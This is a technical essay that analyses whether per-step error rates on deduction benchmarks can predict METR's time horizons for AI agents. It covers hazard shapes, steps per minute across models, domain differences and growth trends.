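Runs might also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If a server fault causes several runs that METR launched together to fail, the extra agreement raises the estimate of k. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from batches that started at different times. The interval for k stayed above 1 for all five leading models in the original set and for three of the five in the newer set that had enough such pairs. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but the test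 would usually have missed a correlation of 0.1. A correlation of at least 0.26 would be needed to bring any of the leading models' estimates in the newer set down to 1.

*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), an anonymous paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, independently reached a similar result. It also uses METR's repeated runs but, by Zhao's account, estimates the distribution of task difficulty from the data instead of assuming a formula for it. After this correction, its Weibull shapes are above 1. The agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of formula, but both analyses rely on the same tasks and human times. The anonymous paper's method may also exaggerate k. When Zhao tried it on four sets of simulated data, the estimates were too high on average, and the intervals missed the true value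 twice.

### A rising hazard or a harder start

Even a precise k would not show that risk rises during a task. Suppose that an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 66% of two-hour tasks, and that all of them are equally difficult apart from their length. There are at least two ways this could happen:

| | First hour of a two-hour task | Second hour, if the first went well | Whole task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
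| The hazard rises during the task | 90% | 73% | 66% |
| The hazard is constant, but twice as high as in a one-hour task | 81% | 81% | 66% |

In the top row, a two-hour task begins just like a one-hour task and then gets riskier. In the bottom row, the agent is more likely to go wrong from the start, perhaps because a larger project has more files to read. The chance of completing the whole task is the same in both rows, so even a thousand runs would produce the same pattern of successes and failures. A check after the first hour would distinguish them, since 90% of runs would still be on course in the top row and 81% in the bottom row.

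Interpreting k as a change in risk within a task requires the prefix assumption, that the start of a long task is as easy as the same work in a short one. Zhao proves that final results can almost never test this assumption. If success falls with length on every task, there is always a set of tasks that satisfies the assumption and produces exactly the same results. Only unusual patterns would contradict it, such as a higher success rate on a longer version of a task than on a shorter one.

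The prefix assumption failed in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, where the same early steps were harder in a longer task. Estimating k from final results alone can also be misleading. For one set of chains, Zhao applied the anonymous paper's method, using only whether each run got every step right, and estimated k at about 7.5. The positions of the first errors within the 48-step runs gave 4.2. The estimate from final results was higher in all five such comparisons, with intervals that did not overlap. This happened only once in 240 simulations that satisfied the prefix assumption. The size of the gap is uncertain because the method often returned the highest k it was allowed.

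If software tasks behave the same way, the estimates from METR's data overstate how much the hazard rises within a task, and the hazard could still be constant within each task. But it would then depend on the length of the whole task as well as its difficulty, so a hazard measured on short tasks would be too low for long ones, and it would still be hard to predict performance on month-long projects from short tests.

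In *Three Hazards under One Horizon* (2026), Mahendrakar argues that constant hazards, steps that become more error-prone, and log-logistic curves describe different levels of the same data. For example, a log-logistic curve can describe the average over many tasks while each task has a constant hazard. According to the paper's subtitle, the choice among the three barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast of high reliability. Zhao reports that Mahendrakar recommends publishing the distribution of success rates across tasks and testing realistic tasks in versions of different lengths.

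Such a test needs a checkpoint partway through the work. In the short version of a software task, for example, an agent might only write a program that reads a data file, while in the longer version it also writes a report based on the data. If the agent writes a working file reader less often in the longer version, the prefix assumption fails for that task. The two versions can use different problems if researchers assign the problems to them at random. When Zhao repeatedly split the set of arithmetic chains in half and used each half at only one length, the test detected the difference in all 200 splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another.

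## Converting deduction steps into human minutes

One error rate can link deduction tests to METR's horizons only if a minute of human work contains a predictable number of steps. Call this number m. A task that takes a person t minutes then contains mt steps, and an agent completes it with probability

S(t) = (1 − ε)^(mt) ≈ exp(−mεt)

The agent's hazard rate is mε per minute, and its half-life is ln(2)/(mε) minutes. For example, if ε were 0.1% and m were ten steps per minute, the hazard rate would be 1% per minute and the half-life would be 69 minutes.

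In this formula, ε is a property of the model and m is a property of the work. A deduction test can predict a new model's horizon only if m is the same for every model and fairly steady across tasks. If m differed between models, a developer would need to know a model's horizon to find its m, so the test could not be used to predict that horizon.

Estimating m does not require counting the steps in a software task. At a success rate of s, a model can complete −ln(s)/ε steps of a test, or −ln(s)/(mε) minutes of software work. Dividing the number of steps by the number of minutes gives m, because ε cancels. An m of 20 means that 20 steps of the test carry as much risk of failure as one minute of software work, not that a minute of work literally contains 20 steps.

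The number of steps per human minute also depends on which people METR times. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues, so a maintainer's minute would contain 5 to 18 times as many steps as a contractor's. This doesn't affect comparisons between models if METR times the same kind of people throughout, because m then changes by the same factor for every model.

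### Steps per minute for five models

The running-sum task allows the most direct comparison, because Sinha and colleagues reported how many steps each model could complete at 80% success, and METR publishes 80% horizons. The 50% horizons of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and DeepSeek R1's comes from an earlier METR report. METR measured all of them on its original task suite. The divisions in this table do not appear in these sources. The last column extends the step counts to 50% success by assuming a constant error rate per step.

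| Model | Steps at 80% success | 80% horizon | Steps per minute at 80% | 50% horizon | Steps per minute at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 27 minutes | 81 | 138 minutes | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | at most 20 minutes | at least 22 | 75 minutes | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 15 minutes | 26 | 109 minutes | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 9 minutes | 13 | 40 minutes | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | over 100 | 4.3 minutes | over 23 | 27 minutes | over 11 |

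The 80% horizon given for Claude Sonnet 4 is an upper limit, based on the record before GPT-5. When METR released its GPT-5 results, LessWrong commenter tdko noted that the previous record was 20 minutes, held by o3 and Claude 4 Opus. The R1 figures are for the January 2025 version, and METR's horizons for the May version were similar.

The number of steps per minute, m, varies between models, from 13 to 81 at 80% success and from 9 to 49 at 50%. For every model, m is also higher at 80% success than at 50%, although a constant error rate would give the same value at both. The two values differ because agents' success declines more gradually with task length than an exponential does.

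Some of the variation is noise. The step counts come from small samples, and a count based on 20 sequences could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2. METR's intervals are also wide, with R1's 80% horizon somewhere between 1.7 and 10 minutes. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons in the same direction. These shared errors would change every model's m together and leave the ratios between models much the same.

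Without GPT-5, the figures are within about a factor of two of each other, which noise could explain. GPT-5 is harder to fit because it completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its 80% horizon was only three times as long. A developer who had calculated m from Grok 4 would have predicted an 80% horizon of 85 minutes for GPT-5, about three times METR's figure. With horizons doubling every seven months, that error equals nearly a year of progress.

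The gap may arise partly because agents can fail software tasks in ways that they can't fail a running sum. Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed runs by o1, and only seven involved faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic. In 16, the agent gave up too early, and in six it planned badly or chose the wrong tool. If GPT-5 made far fewer reasoning errors than earlier models but still gave up early or planned badly, its step count would have grown much faster than its horizon.

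Alternatively, models may divide the same work into different numbers of steps. Sinha and colleagues warn that in realistic tasks, both the number of actions and the accuracy of each can depend on the agent's plan. METR reports that agents usually take fewer actions than people, partly because they often write code in one attempt instead of building it up gradually. But GPT-5 has a higher m than the other models, and it would have a lower one if stronger models needed fewer steps.

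METR's change of task suite allows another check, which doesn't involve running sums. In January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and estimated horizons again on the new set. If the new suite differed only in m, every model's horizon would have changed by the same factor. Instead, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while o3's rose by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%.

The new estimates were mostly within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have most of their tasks in common. Chance should therefore have moved the estimates less than the intervals suggest. Horizons depend mainly on short tasks for weak models and on long tasks for strong ones. Most likely, short tasks are harder on average in the new suite and long tasks are easier, which would mean that m differs between short and long tasks.

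### Why agreement in ranking proves little

The models' ranking is much steadier than m. Ranking the five by running-sum steps gives the same order as ranking them by 50% horizon, except that Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, whose step counts differ by 12%, change places. Two random orderings of five models would agree this closely only about 4% of the time.

A correlation across models between the number of deduction steps they can complete and their task horizons is weak evidence for a shared error rate, because better models tend to do better at almost everything. Taller children usually know more words because they are older, but this doesn't provide a way to convert centimeters into vocabulary. Similarly, more training could make a model better at both running sums and software work through separate skills. For a single error rate to explain both, a model that can complete twice as many steps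 must also have twice the horizon.

### The strongest models in ProLong

The running-sum task is simpler than a deduction, so ProLong would be a better test, but the two models that do best on it have no measured horizons to compare with their scores. In its list of horizons, last updated in May 2026, METR names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as recent models it had not measured.

The time horizons of neighboring models can roughly substitute for GPT-5.5's. METR estimates 50% horizons of 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5's score at depth 20 implies an error rate of about 0.06% per rule, or a 50% horizon of about 1,200 rules. If its time horizon is between those two estimates, m is between 1.7 and 3.4 rules per minute.

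Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, where the median program grows from about 320 to 670 rules. If its 50% horizon is in that range, and it has the same 12-hour time horizon as Claude Opus 4.6, m is between 0.4 and 0.9 rules per minute, which is two to eight times lower than GPT-5.5's.

GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in ProLong, but the neighboring OpenAI models had time horizons no longer than that of Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that, among stronger models, even the ranking in ProLong might not match the ranking by time horizon. However, Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, and Opus 4.7's may be different.

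The two tests also give different error rates. GPT-5's running-sum count implies an ε of 0.010% per step. GPT-5.5, a later model, has an ε about six times as high per rule in ProLong. A ProLong rule is harder to apply than an addition because the model first has to find it. A per-step error rate from one artificial test therefore can't be applied even to another artificial test until someone works out how many steps of one equal a step of the other.

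### Curves that bend in opposite directions

The two curves also have different shapes. The table compares how much the negative log of the success rate grows when a problem's length doubles. The ProLong figures come from the average results at depths 6 and 10, corrected for guessing and for errors at depth 0. The agents' figures come from the Weibull shape parameters of 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models.

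| Results | Measure of length | Effect of doubling the length on negative log success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProLong | Depth | Multiplies it by about 7 |
| ProLong | Number of rules | Multiplies it by about 2 |
| Constant error rate | Any | Multiplies it by 2 |
| METR's agents | Human task time | Multiplies it by 1.5 to 1.9 |

If each level of depth took a person the same number of minutes, no single error rate could make success fall both steeply with depth and gently with human time.

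Counting rules instead of levels removes most of the problem on the deduction side, because doubling the depth from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of rules by 19. A person working through the proof by hand would probably take time proportional to the number of rules, since they would have to find and apply each one. The ProLong curve might then be close to an exponential when plotted against human time.

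This solution fits poorly with METR's idea of a long task, which excludes work that many people could do in parallel, such as the separate branches of a ProLong proof. If only sequential steps count, a depth-20 problem has 20 steps instead of 1,820, and the error rate per step again rises with depth.

Differences in difficulty between tasks may be flattening the agents' curve. In its FAQ, METR discusses tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. ProLong's problems vary much less in difficulty because the same generator builds all of them, so this effect should flatten its curve very little.

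Together, growing step counts and mixed difficulty could reconcile the two shapes with a constant hazard within each task. But mε would then differ from task to task, which would make predictions much less useful. In Moss's analysis of METR's data, a task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. If a deduction test correctly predicted 80% success on an average task of some length, then with constant hazards, success on tasks of the same length would be 35% for one a standard deviation harder and 95% for one a standard deviation easier.

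Besides mixed difficulty, the agents' curve might also flatten because long tasks contain fewer risky steps per minute, for instance if people spend more of the time reading or waiting for programs to finish. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 and a fixed ε, a ten-hour task would contain only four times as many risky steps as a one-hour task. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is consistent with this explanation.

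At the other end of the range, METR's single-step tasks take people 1 to 30 seconds, so software work made up entirely of such steps would have an m of 2 to 60. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between these tasks and METR's longer ones, which suggests that the longer tasks are not simply strings of single steps.

### Horizons in different kinds of work

A useful value of m would also have to hold outside software. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks for which it could find or estimate human times. It used the same logistic curve as before, with a correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks have only an overall score available, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed its average software slope for those.

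Software, competition mathematics and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. These horizons are out of date, since Kinniment and colleagues reported software horizons of up to about 27 hours in November 2026. The ratios between domains are still informative because they compare models from the same period.

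If ε were the same in every domain, a minute of computer use would have to contain 40 to 100 times as many steps as a minute of programming. At ten steps per minute in programming, computer use would require 7 to 17 steps per second, more than a person could perform. More likely, each computer-use step is harder for the models. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR notes that inaccurate clicking may not explain the similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read web pages as text.

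A weaker version of the hypothesis would give each domain its own m. Horizons could then differ widely between domains, but as a model's ε fell, they would all grow at the same rate. Computer use fits this fairly well, since its horizons started much lower than those in other domains but grew about as fast.

Other results fit less well. Within software and reasoning, doubling times ranged from two to six months. In a year, a horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold and one that doubles every six months grows fourfold, so the ratio between them would change by a factor of 16. The true spread may be smaller, because METR considers any individual benchmark's result noisy and the benchmarks did not all cover the same models. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, but that is a separate system, so its result isn't evidence about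 whether a language model has one error rate.

The slope of success against human time also varies. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, success fell steeply as human time increased. METR suspects that the harder problems there differ in more than length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This contrast is uncertain because the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of times. If it is real, questions that take people longer are riskier for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly any riskier for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no fixed m could describe both models.

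Video benchmarks are the clearest case of tasks that get longer without needing more steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If its errors on the short videos came from a constant hazard per minute of video, its accuracy on half-hour videos would be at most 5%, apart from lucky guesses.

METR suggests that the number of basic steps depends on the question, not on the length of the video. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between length and accuracy, it ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, whose creators had marked the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those parts lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

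These results show that a length measured in minutes can be almost unrelated to the number of steps at which a model might fail. They don't directly show that METR's measure fails, because METR uses human task time, which differs from video length when a person skips through a video to find the answer.

### Growth over time

Since the half-life is ln(2)/(mε), steady exponential growth in the horizon requires a steady exponential fall in ε if m is fixed.

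One explanation for such a fall is that each task consists of subtasks drawn from a large pool, most of which the agent can do. A longer task is more likely to include a subtask that the agent can't do. The per-step error rate is then the share of subtasks in the pool that the agent can't do. If that share is 2%, the agent will succeed on half of tasks with 34 subtasks. Training on more examples reduces the share, and when it falls to 1%, the horizon doubles to 69 subtasks.

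This account does not yet explain why the share would fall exponentially. A possible reason is that developers have increased training data exponentially, and that the share falls as a power of the amount of data. For illustration, if quadrupling the data halved the share, horizons would double about every seven months with ten times more data each year, and every twelve months with four times more. On this account, horizons would grow more slowly if useful data became harder to obtain. The account does not easily explain why the same trained model succeeds more often when it has more time to reason.

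The error rate in this account reflects subtasks that the agent cannot do. Such a subtask will defeat the agent in every run, as happened with about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon. A deduction test mostly measures slips on steps the model can do, because a model that fails a deep deduction has usually applied the same kind of rule correctly on shallower problems. More practice with easy inferences could make slips rarer without teaching the model any of the missing subtasks. Both kinds of error reduce success on long problems, but they need not fall at the same rate.

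A long record of deduction results would show whether they do. METR found that horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days on its enlarged suite, compared with 165 days on the original one. If m is fixed, ε must have fallen about sevenfold per year at the first rate and fivefold at the second. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would fall tenfold per year.

The expected growth in reachable depth depends on what counts as a step. If each level is one step, a tenfold fall in ε over a year should make reachable depth ten times greater. If each rule is a step, reachable depth should increase by only about eight levels per year, because the number of rules in ProLong doubles about every 2.3 levels between depths 10 and 20.

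No published series appears to exist that could be used to test either prediction on the models METR has measured. Earlier deduction benchmarks stopped at five steps, too few to find the limits of current models. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight models released within about two months of one another, and none appears to be on METR's list.

The closest substitute is the running-sum task. Between DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August, the number of steps models could complete with 80% success grew by a factor of up to 22, while the 80% task horizon grew sixfold. Two models from different developers are too few to establish a trend, and R1 was not the leading model when it came out. A proper test would run successive models from the same developers, over several years, on both a single deduction benchmark and METR's tasks.
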